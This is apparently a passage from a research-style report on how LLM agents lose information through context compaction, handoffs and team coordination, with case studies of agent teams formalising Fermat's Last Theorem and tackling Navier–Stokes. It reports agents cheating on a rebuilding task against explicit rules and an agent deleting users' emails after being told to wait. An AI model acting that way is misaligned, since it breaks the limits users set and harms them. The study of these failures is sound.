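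Giving a small model more context can make it perform worse. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, tested Qwen3.5-9B on ContextBench, where it had to choose which part of a software project to work on next and what kind of action to take. It got both right 63.3% of the time with only its own partial view, but 29.4% of the time when it also received everything another agent had seen.

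Larger models cope better. Salle and colleagues compacted the histories of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at limits ranging from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the choice of limit made no clear difference to the models' scores. But a higher limit fills more of the context window while requiring fewer summaries, so the two effects may have cancelled out. Even the highest limit used less than 40% of these models' windows.

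### What a summary leaves out

The agents in that experiment spent hours reproducing research papers, rebuilding existing programs and training small language models. At the lowest limit, the GPT models compacted their histories 15 to 28 times per run. GPT-5.4 did no worse in runs with 16 or more compactions. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 38% on reproducing papers at the lowest limit, compared with about 60% when it could keep at least 260,000 tokens. These scores are rough because they come from three papers with two runs each.

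Agents could recover from so many compactions because their code stayed on disk, where they could reread it, but their instructions did not. The program-rebuilding task opens with three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and don't derive the new program from the old one or wrap it. After a compaction, the agent knows these rules only if the summary includes them. The models were prompted to include constraints that should persist, but GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6's left out 0.51.

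The agents that cheated started before the first compaction, so the missing rules don't explain why they did it. The cheating may even have caused the omissions, if a model that is already breaking a rule is less likely to write it down.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found a clearer effect on behaviour. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary, and the user sent a neutral message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37%), and in two of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent deleted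 emails in 13 sessions instead of 30. So the missing instruction caused many of the deletions, but not all.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions of this kind into other histories, and the summaries kept 17% of them on average. Retention depended heavily on the length of the history. On one set, it was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell steadily as the histories grew to 100,000.

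Salle and colleagues found a much higher figure in 44 real coding sessions, where 81% of 269 user instructions survived the next compaction. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues built many of their histories by joining unrelated conversations, which makes an early instruction look already dealt with. But the summarisers Wang and colleagues tested also kept at most 28.6% of the instructions in real GitHub issues, so the quality of the summariser probably matters too. Most of those summarisers were small open models, and two of the methods tested did not use an LLM to write the summary and kept almost nothing.

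In the real sessions, summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building by looking at the half-finished product, but it cannot tell from the product that the user said not to touch a certain file. The billing team's tax rule is an instruction about what to build, the type that summaries lose least often.

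### Summaries of summaries

On a long job, each summary is based on the one before, which is why *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) treats a single compaction as the most favourable case for the agent. Salle and colleagues counted how many of the three opening rules were missing at different points in a run:

| Compaction | Rules missing, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 |
| 10th | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.41 |
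| 30th | 2.65 |

The first summary lost about 31% of the rules, but later ones lost an average of only about 7% of what remained, so about 36% of the rules survived ten compactions. If every summary had lost as large a share as the first, fewer than 3% would have survived. Later summaries may lose less because they tend to copy a list that already exists.

This curve may still overstate how quickly any one model loses rules. The GPT models' summaries left out more rules on average than Claude Opus 4.6's, and the GPT models probably account for more of the later measurements because they compacted more often. The figure for the 30th compaction is close to GPT-5.3-Codex's average over all its summaries.

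Summaries can also introduce errors. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025), He, Narayan and colleagues had small models condense long documents so that a larger model could answer questions about them. Of the faulty summaries, 36.3% contained a wrong answer, 33.3% contained no answer, and 30.4% left out necessary details. When a summary contains a wrong answer, the agent reading it sees no gap that would signal a problem. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) warns that nobody can detect such an error from the compacted context alone, so the next summary is likely to repeat it.

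### Facts that don't arrive and facts that nobody uses

When a team of LLM agents gives a wrong answer, one agent may have left a needed fact out of its messages, or the agent that received the fact may have failed to use it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) separates these causes using tasks simple enough for exact calculation.

Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. Both types are equally likely, so each agent alone can only give a 50% chance that the delivery matches the order. Exchanging these probabilities doesn't help, because they are accurate but leave out the connector types, which the agents need to compare to get the answer. In a larger version with 60 cases, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, and passing on the underlying facts gave 60.

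A second task tested whether agents choose the right facts to send. One agent held a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and another knew which entry mattered. Their messages could use only 64 tokens in total. Two Qwen models answered 74 of 100 cases correctly when the table holder sent entries without knowing the question, and all 100 when the other agent asked first. Asking first had no advantage when a more compact code fitted the whole table into the 64 tokens. The advantage also depended on agents asking properly. Gemma-4-E4B left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges where it was meant to ask first, and did slightly worse in those 50 than when the table holder sent entries without being asked.

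To test how well a model uses the facts it receives, Chu and Shen compressed a table of 1,024 entries into one message and checked that all of it had arrived. Qwen3.5-27B still got three of 25 answers wrong, but it got all 25 right when given eight times as much room to reason. The errors came from too little reasoning about a message that was hard to read, rather than from information lost in the handoff.

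Xie and colleagues divide the same path into three stages. Information about the right action starts in the sender's context, moves into the message, then into the receiver's understanding, and finally into what the receiver does. Some can disappear at each stage, so

total loss = loss in sending + loss in absorbing + loss in acting

In the billing project, omitting the tax exception from the summary was a loss in sending. If the summary had mentioned the exception but the next agent had misread it, the loss would have been in absorbing. If the agent had understood the exception but deleted the rule anyway, the loss would have been in acting. Xie and colleagues isolated the last two by giving the same saved message to different receivers, so any difference in results had to come from the receivers. Some receivers identified the right item to work on but still took the wrong action.

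They also prove that a short message can contain everything relevant and still be useless to a particular receiver. In the case they construct, the receiver makes no errors when given the full record but does almost no better than a coin toss when given the message instead, because it can't use the information in that form.

Their measurements with Qwen3.5-9B as the receiver go in both directions:

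| Test | No message | Full record | Message from a larger model | Message from the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (finding code) | 63.3% | 29.4% | 77.5% | 56.5% |
| ToolSandbox (using tools) | 88.9% | 90.3% | 65.3% | 91.7% |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 98.0% | 100% | 75.0% | 91.0% |

A good message helped the receiving model a great deal when it lacked context, but a message from the larger model made it perform much worse when it already had nearly all the information it needed. Xie and colleagues suggest that a stronger sender may write messages that are longer or in a form that is harder for the receiver to use.

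### Teams that hold the answer and miss it

In August 2026, Anthropic published a version of the hidden-profile test, in which human committees usually fail to pool their private facts. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, and each agent held only part of the decisive evidence. After discussion, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, over 400 trials. Groups running on other Claude models did so in 17% to 36% of trials, below the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time, so most groups' difficulty lay in pooling the facts.

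Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar test, with four answer options, on an open model. Debating agents that each saw part of the evidence scored below chance. They also scored below agents that received irrelevant messages with mismatched content.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person. In one of its four simulated settings, urgent patients call a clinic whose calendar is full. To fit one in, an agent has to rebook a patient who has a routine appointment. Either one coordinator handles every call, or each caller has a separate agent and the agents can message one another. In half of the scenarios, a patient's information arrives in one call, and in the other half in pieces over two to five calls.

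| Model | One call: coordinator | One call: team | Several calls: coordinator | Several calls: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

The GPT teams fell behind mainly because the facts were scattered. The Claude Opus 5 team was about as far behind when each patient's facts came in one call, so missing information can't be its main problem. When it failed to properly book a patient whose facts were scattered, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases, and the agent responsible had them at its last action in 57%. Its agents often booked a later day rather than move someone else's appointment. For Claude Sonnet 5, all the facts reached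 a single agent in only 47% of the failures, so communication was a bigger part of the problem.

New instructions fixed most of the team's failures. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. The Claude Opus 5 team's success rate over all scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Only the team got the new instructions, though, so this doesn't show that a team is better than a well-instructed coordinator.

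In another setting, agents placed a group food order or booked a shared trip, and one user had a special request. In at least 94% of cases, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but it was in that agent's context when the order went through in only 47% to 67% of cases. When a request had been sent but was missing from the context, the agent had not read its messages yet. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Claude Opus 5 cases without changes, 45.5% succeeded. When the software refused to place an order while messages were unread, 73.1% succeeded.

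The team's disadvantage in these settings comes partly from conflicting interests, because the agents' users were competing for appointments, money or computing time. Agents with a shared goal would avoid that part of the problem, but they would still have to read each other's messages.

### Larger teams and different structures

Each agent added to a group brings more information, but also more messages to read and another agent to wait for. In a game that Thomson Reuters describes, each agent sees one piece of a flag. Accuracy rose as the group grew to about 16 agents and then fell, even though each new agent brought another piece.

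Large teams can also stall. When Paliskara and colleagues had agents share a limited computing budget, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a leader told to rank jobs by value made the Claude teams better than a single coordinator at four and eight users, but not at sixteen.

How far an error spreads depends on who reads whose work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared team structures across 260 controlled configurations. Xie and colleagues cite it among studies finding that some structures amplify errors more than others, and Paliskara and colleagues cite its finding that coordination lowers accuracy on sequential tasks. One reason may be that in sequential work each agent builds on the last one's output, so an uncorrected error reaches every later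 agent. When agents work on independent parts, an error affects fewer of them, but someone still has to catch it when the parts are combined.

### What each remedy recovers

The easiest improvement is to keep the user's original request. The agents in *RECAP* (2026) keep the opening prompt and their most recent action alongside each summary. In the program-rebuilding task, this would have preserved all three rules through every compaction because they were in the opening prompt, but it does not protect instructions that arrive later.

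To protect the user's constraints, Wang and colleagues built an extractor that copies them into a separate list and attaches the list to every summary. It kept more than 90% of them in all three kinds of conversation tested, and agents then complied with 93.4% to 96.3%. In the hardest kind, the extractor kept 90.3%, while a summariser prompted to attend to constraints kept fewer than 40%. The separate list works because the constraints don't have to share space with the account of what happened in the task.

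Structured notes apply this idea more widely. The computer-use agents in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) keep goals, constraints, decisions, failed attempts, open questions and references to files under separate headings. They also distinguish actions they ordered from results they saw, so that a note saying "exported the spreadsheet" isn't later taken as confirmation that the file exists. *FOCUS* (2026) instructs the model to copy figures, quotations and names exactly and to record where each came from. But a heading doesn't guarantee that the model will write anything under it, as the dropped anti-cheating rules show.

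A harness can also save the complete history and tell the agent where to find it. Salle and colleagues tried this, and it did not improve scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as before on reproducing papers, while GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 38% to about 24%. The agents' own files already contained most of what these tasks required, so the saved history added little. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) gives a more general reason that saved records go unused, which is that an agent that doesn't know what was removed has little reason to look for it. The same paper describes a summary as a prediction of what the rest of the session will need. The alternative is to shorten or drop entries by a fixed rule, such as clearing old tool results and leaving a marker in their place. This requires no prediction, and the marker at least shows the agent where something is missing.

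Recursive language models, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab introduced in 2025, avoid summarising the input in advance:

1. The harness stores the long text as a variable in a programming environment, outside the context window.
2. The model sees the question and writes code to search the text or cut it into pieces.
3. It calls itself on the pieces that matter, each in a fresh context.
4. It combines the answers, and can go back for more.

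The model receives the question before it selects what to read, so it doesn't have to predict what will matter. Salle and colleagues report that this method did better than compaction on GPT-5. Compaction scored 70.5 on a web-research test where the answer depends on a few documents, but 0.1 on a test where the answer depends on almost every line. In both tests the text was complete from the start, whereas a working agent's history keeps growing and the question keeps changing.

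Knowing the question also makes ordinary summaries much better. He and colleagues gave the question to the summarisers they tested. On medical records, a larger model using summaries from the best small summarisers scored four points higher than GPT-4o did when it read everything itself. Enlarging the summariser from about 1 billion weights to 7 billion raised accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the model that read the summaries from 70 billion to 405 billion raised it by at most 12%. A research system built this way, with summarisers small enough to run on a laptop, reached 99% of a leading model's accuracy at 26% of the cost of using that model through its provider.

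A more radical remedy is for models to pass on their internal numbers instead of text. While a model works, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and stores related numbers in its key-value cache. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys 18 systems in which one agent passes these numbers directly to another. A written token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, whereas the hidden state behind it has room for more than 40,000, which can include information about alternatives the model didn't output and how uncertain it was. This comparison overstates the hidden state's advantage, because the information it holds may not all be useful and a message can contain many tokens.

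An agent that receives another's whole cache can carry on as if it had read everything the sender read. This saves the time needed to write and reread a message, and avoids losing facts when the sender puts them into words. But the receiver also gets the sender's full context, with all the distractions that made Qwen3.5-9B do worse. The models have to be the same or closely matched, and people can't read the cache. Liu recommends passing internal states between closely linked agents that exchange intermediate results, and using text wherever people need to check the work. The survey doesn't rank the methods by their reported gains, because the studies used different models, hardware and baselines.

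### When one agent beats several

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves from the data processing inequality that discussion can't add information when every agent receives the same evidence. It can still help by adding computation, but a single agent can usually use that computation better. Across nine published studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 points lower than single models that got several attempts or a similar budget. The single models had the higher average in eight of the studies and the teams in one. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

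Discussion between agents can correct wrong answers, but it can also make right ones wrong, as when a model revises its own work. If each round corrects 30% of wrong agents and misleads 10% of right ones, discussion helps only while fewer than 75% of them are right. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* found a similar limit on tasks with tools. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the gains from using several agents level off once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time.

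Several agents work better than one when the evidence doesn't fit into one context window, when the work divides into nearly independent parts, or when a clean context is more useful than a full one. In a 2025 passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic recommends teams for the first two cases. It reports that its own teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a single agent about four times as many. Teams are also unavoidable when the evidence is private, as when agents work for different companies.

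A team can share what it knows through common records as well as messages. In the clinic, the agents also had shared patient notes and a calendar. When Paliskara and colleagues took away direct messages, the Claude Opus 5 team improved from 69.5% to 81.0%, and only one of the five models did worse. A common record that agents check when they need it can be better than messages that interrupt them.

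### How much of the loss is inherent

Some loss is unavoidable when a summary is too short to cover every question readers may have and they can't return to the source. The agents with the two connectors show another kind of unavoidable loss, because even the most skilful estimates of the probabilities would not have been useful.

On the tasks tested so far, most of the measured loss occurred because the harness or the model badly handled information that fitted, so it belongs to neither kind. A 10,000-token summary can hold up to about 150,000 bits, and three rules or a sentence about tax take up very little of that. With the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 left out less than a fifth as many rules as GPT-5.3-Codex. Keeping constraints in a separate list raised their retention from 17% to over 90%, a check for unread messages fixed many failed orders, and three instructions removed most of the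 clinic team's failures.

These remedies worked partly because the experimenters already knew what was going missing. Wang and colleagues built an extractor for constraints because constraints were disappearing, and Paliskara and colleagues wrote their instructions after studying the failures. In a month-long project, the important fact may be of a kind that nobody thought to protect. The only complete safeguard then is the original record, which an agent will check only if it suspects that something is missing. In the billing project, the code had two rounding rules and the notes had only one. This mismatch was a sign that something was missing from the notes, but the agent took it as a reason to delete.

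## What large teams of agents have finished, and where they fall short

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They wrote about six billion tokens in 11 days, enough to fill a million-token context window 6,000 times. A larger team later repeated the job in little more than a day, and OpenAI's agents solved a famous open problem about fluids.

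| | Fermat, August | Fermat, repeat | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | About 10,000 in the successful group |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 88 hours, then 17 to formalise the proof |
| Output tokens | 6 billion | 2 billion | 130 billion |
| Shared state | A graph of statements | A database and a code repository | Messages, and insights combined across groups |
| Checker | Lean | Lean | Lean, once the agents had a proof |
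| Human help | A published proof and occasional priorities | 60 statements, a sketch of the route and 47 proved lemmas | The choice of problem, and moving agents and ideas between groups |

All three projects are in mathematics, where a computer can check a finished proof. Models have done much worse on work that only people can judge.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Formalising it in Lean requires writing out every step, including the obvious ones a human reader would fill in, and proving most of the background, because only a tiny fraction of mathematics has been formalised. Mathematicians expected the work to take years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London holds a five-year grant to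 do it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

Claude's first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents had some early success but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, adds that they lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated one another's work. The agents were already writing in Lean, so a very good checker was not enough to keep them coordinated. It could reject a bad proof but not show an agent what the team needed next.

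The agents succeeded after they moved to Prove2Me, the laboratory's platform for formalising mathematics. DAPLab (2026) describes its key idea as a single shared tree of statements, linked by Lean proofs. The work went roughly as follows:

1. Fermat's Last Theorem went at the top of the tree.
2. An agent split a statement into smaller statements that together would prove it.
3. Other agents usually checked that each new statement was true as written.
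4. An agent looked up which unproved statements were ready to work on, and chose one.
5. It wrote a proof in a separate file. If Lean accepted the proof, the platform marked the statement as proved.
6. Other agents could find the result through a description in ordinary language and use it in their own proofs.

An agent that lost its history could therefore recover the state of the project by looking at the tree. Many agents could also work in parallel without editing the same file.

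The tree worked so well partly because mathematics is unusual in that an agent can use a theorem without knowing how another agent proved it. A proof may run to hundreds of lines, but the next proof needs only the theorem's statement and the fact that it was proved. The billing team's note that the tax code was finished looked similar, but it left out something that later work depended on.

Splitting the project also made most of its parts small. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems, so the agents wrote an average of about 200,000 tokens per theorem, or a fifth of a million-token context window. Some theorems must have taken far more, and the average doesn't count what the agents read. Even so, an agent rarely needed much of the project in its context.

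Compounding errors would have ruined the project without Lean. If each theorem had an independent 1% chance of containing an unnoticed mistake, the chance that all 29,511 were right would be less than one in 10^128. Lean rejected faulty proofs, so the agents had to try again instead of building later work on them.

### What Lean could not check

Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether a plan is sensible. It also can't quickly expose a false statement, because failing to prove a statement doesn't show that it is false. The agents had to judge both for themselves, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives examples from their reasoning. On the third day, one agent dropped its planned route after another pointed out that it relied on a false claim about the coefficients of certain functions. On the fourth day, an agent checked another agent's estimate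 that one lemma would take a few days, and found that the proof needed a theorem by Kenneth Ribet, which the project had estimated would take months.

Such checks caught several false statements before agents had spent much time on them. But Claude chose most of the published examples, so they don't show how often the agents missed a mistake.

The agents were poor at forecasting their own progress. On the morning of the fifth day, they still estimated in their shared plan that the remaining work on a theorem by Barry Mazur would take one to three weeks. They finished it that evening. The error did little harm, since an overly cautious schedule doesn't affect whether a proof is valid. In a business, the same error might lead a manager to cancel the project.

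People wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal, though Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, occasionally set priorities with instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from earlier formalisation projects, so the overall plan came from people, as it did in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. But the Hanoi agents had a rule for every move, while the Fermat agents had to work out for themselves how to divide a research-level argument into tens of thousands of statements.

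Buzzard called the achievement extraordinary and said it shows that AI-written formal proofs are now solid enough for others to build on. The Next Web reports that he also said we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Both assessments are reasonable, because the agents turned a known argument into a form that a computer can check and did not discover a new one. Since the argument was already known, the main difficulty was carrying out an enormous plan without losing track of it, which makes the project valuable evidence about long tasks.

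Even Lean can accept a false proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let a very short false proof of the same theorem pass. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and a later version fixes it. Anthropic also ran two external checkers on its own proof. One confirmed that the final theorem matches the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library. This check guards against a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Such precautions matter more when agents write the proofs, because a team that submits tens of thousands of them has many more chances to hit a bug than one mathematician does.

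### A thousand agents with general tools

In the repeat of the experiment, as Martin describes, Anthropic removed both Prove2Me and the researcher who set priorities. It gave the team other help:

- a list of 60 statements to prove, consisting of the final theorem and 59 milestones, each with a one-line description
- the definitions used in those statements
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route
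- 47 lemmas that agents had proved in August

One agent was the lead, told to divide and assign the work. The other 999 were helpers, told to expect work from the lead and ask when a task was unclear. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record what they had finished. They kept their Lean files and plans in a shared Git repository, and a grader checked every proof they submitted to the main branch. The only messages from outside were 19 automatic reminders of the time left, which also encouraged the lead to keep going.

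The team used a third as many tokens as in August and wrote a proof one-seventh as long, at just under two million lines. Much of the August proof was evidently unnecessary. But the repeat used a newer model and started with the lemmas and milestones, so nobody can tell how much of the saving came from better coordination.

The 59 milestones partly filled the role of the upper part of the August tree by dividing a long route into sections and giving the lead a natural way to assign work. The experiment therefore shows that agents can use ordinary tools to organise themselves around a good outline. It is weaker evidence that they could have written the outline, although the August team had created its own tree from a published proof.

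Adding agents also reduced how much each one had to remember. Two billion tokens split among 1,000 agents averages two million each, or about two full context windows. If 50 agents did the work in August, each wrote about 120 million tokens. A large team replaces many of the handoffs between one agent's successive context windows with handoffs to other agents. This helps only if the work can be split into separate parts, as a proof can.

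Some of the early difficulties came from hardware limits rather than context or errors. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on a single machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. It later gave each of the 1,000 agents its own small virtual machine.

Much smaller projects can also work this way. Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Their agents worked together entirely through Prove2Me and finished in three days.

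### Ten thousand agents on an open problem

The agents on the Navier–Stokes project had no published proof to follow. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company's agents proved that it can, in a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth external force.

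OpenAI had groups of agents work on different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Some tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that they can break down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution as a starting point. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass the most useful insights from each group to the others. One group, with about 10,000 agents running at once, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

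The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. Unless the messages were extremely long, most of what any agent worked out never reached another. The sceptic is right that a team loses a lot of information this way. The loss didn't prevent success here, because the team needed only one complete proof, and so only a small part of what its members had tried.

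OpenAI describes the formalisation as a separate stage of this project, in which GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to put the finished proof into Lean. So, unlike the Fermat teams, the agents apparently did not depend on a formal check at every step. They could still test ideas by running code, and a careful reader can often spot an error in a mathematical argument. But of the three cases, this is the clearest example of agents keeping a long, original line of work sound before a complete formal check.

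People made several of the important decisions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but also says that mathematicians at OpenAI directed them. OpenAI chose the problems after hearing a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, which suggested that such results were achievable. It then recognised that the result on viscosity-free fluids made Navier–Stokes the most promising target. It isn't clear that the agents would have shifted their effort to Navier–Stokes on their own.

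The success also doesn't show how often such a team succeeds. OpenAI began with all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, then concentrated on one. The agents used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, which Willison estimates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The work on Navier–Stokes alone would cost about $6.5 million at that price. That is a low price for a problem of this importance, but few businesses could spend as much on a project that might produce nothing.

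### Work without a quick checker

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR also reported on tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

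In the same report, METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Either way, models have improved. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, partly because each result depends on people's opinions.

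Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured judgement more narrowly. They showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which one experienced researchers had preferred. They used only the 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly and largely agreed. Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model may have done hardly better than chance.

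A pair of proposals takes up little of a context window, and the model doesn't have to summarise anything, pass work on or avoid errors over thousands of steps. Its low score must therefore have another cause. It might lack good judgement about research, or the experience the researchers gained from years of seeing projects succeed and fail. It might also have had good reasons to disagree with them, since the test treats their preferences as the right answers.

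Choosing a question seems to be harder for models than answering one. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. This is a demanding comparison, because most political scientists would also fail to improve on a leading colleague's questions. Hall and Myers also mention a contrary analysis, which found that AI's taste in experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. "Taste" evidently covers several abilities, and models may have only some of them.

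OpenAI divides work between people and agents in a similar way. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue, even though some of the company's researchers use agents heavily. Their bills for coding agents run as high as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

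Later figures from OpenAI show how often its agents finished real research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

Task length explains only part of the failures. When tasks became twice as long, agents' success rate fell from 46% to 35%. If they had failed at a constant rate, it would have fallen to about 21%. The type of task made a bigger difference. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

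Engineers can test the speed and correctness of the code that had the low success rate, so these figures also don't divide simply into checkable and uncheckable work. Checking a result helps only if the agent can produce a good one within a reasonable number of attempts. For real work, the tests may also cover only some of what the engineers want.

Companies that combine agents with human judgement are making very good progress overall. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck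 that would stop further acceleration. This would be surprising if agents' weak judgement were holding research back badly.

The assessment is limited as evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't evaluate it, and the agents worked alongside people who could supply the judgement they lacked. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to verify.

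### Poor judgement or hidden losses

This contrast may exist because judgement has replaced context as the main limit. Teams of agents can now keep track of projects thousands of times larger than a context window, but models are still poor at choosing a question, recognising a good plan or telling a strong argument from a weak one. Training could produce this gap. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics, where software can score an answer immediately. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

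On this view, larger context windows and better notes would help little with the tasks models now do worst. The argument from limited context would then be mostly irrelevant, although sceptics could make one about judgement instead.

The other explanation is that the damage from lost information is harder to see in mathematics. When an agent on the Fermat project forgot that a lemma existed, another agent might prove it again, which wasted tokens but left the final theorem correct. When an agent on the billing project loses the tax rule, customers get wrong invoices. We can therefore tell little from a correct proof about how much the team forgot.

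The Fermat project gives this explanation some support. Its early teams duplicated work and lost track of dependencies, and even the successful August team wrote seven times as much as the later team. The deleted emails and misplaced requests in the experiments on compaction and teamwork are also hard to blame on judgement alone, because many of those failures became rarer once the agent had the missing information back in its context.

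Hidden losses can't explain the results on short judgement tasks such as TASTE, however, because the model had both proposals in front of it. If the argument is that teams succeed only because Lean corrects every step, it also fits poorly with the Navier–Stokes project, where the formal check apparently came at the end. Still, that project is a single success in a field where a good argument leaves relatively little to interpretation. It doesn't show how teams would do on a month-long business project with unclear and changing goals.

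Teams of agents are probably limited by both their judgement and their records, and each limit makes the other worse. Agents with better judgement would notice more of the gaps in their records, and there would be fewer gaps to notice if the records were better.

Experiments could estimate how much each one contributes. A team could formalise a theorem without access to Lean, and the experimenters could then check the final version for the mistakes that Lean normally removes. For work that needs judgement, they could give one agent the complete record of a project and another only the team's summaries, and ask both to make the next important decision. If both chose badly, better summaries wouldn't have helped.

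People also struggle without a quick way to check their work. In the first year after a German prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem was announced in 1908, mathematicians and amateurs produced 621 incorrect proofs. Wiles's first version contained a serious gap, which a reviewer found only after two months of intensive checking, and Wiles needed another year to repair it. Human teams have done important work without quick checks, but slowly and with many failures that others had to find later.
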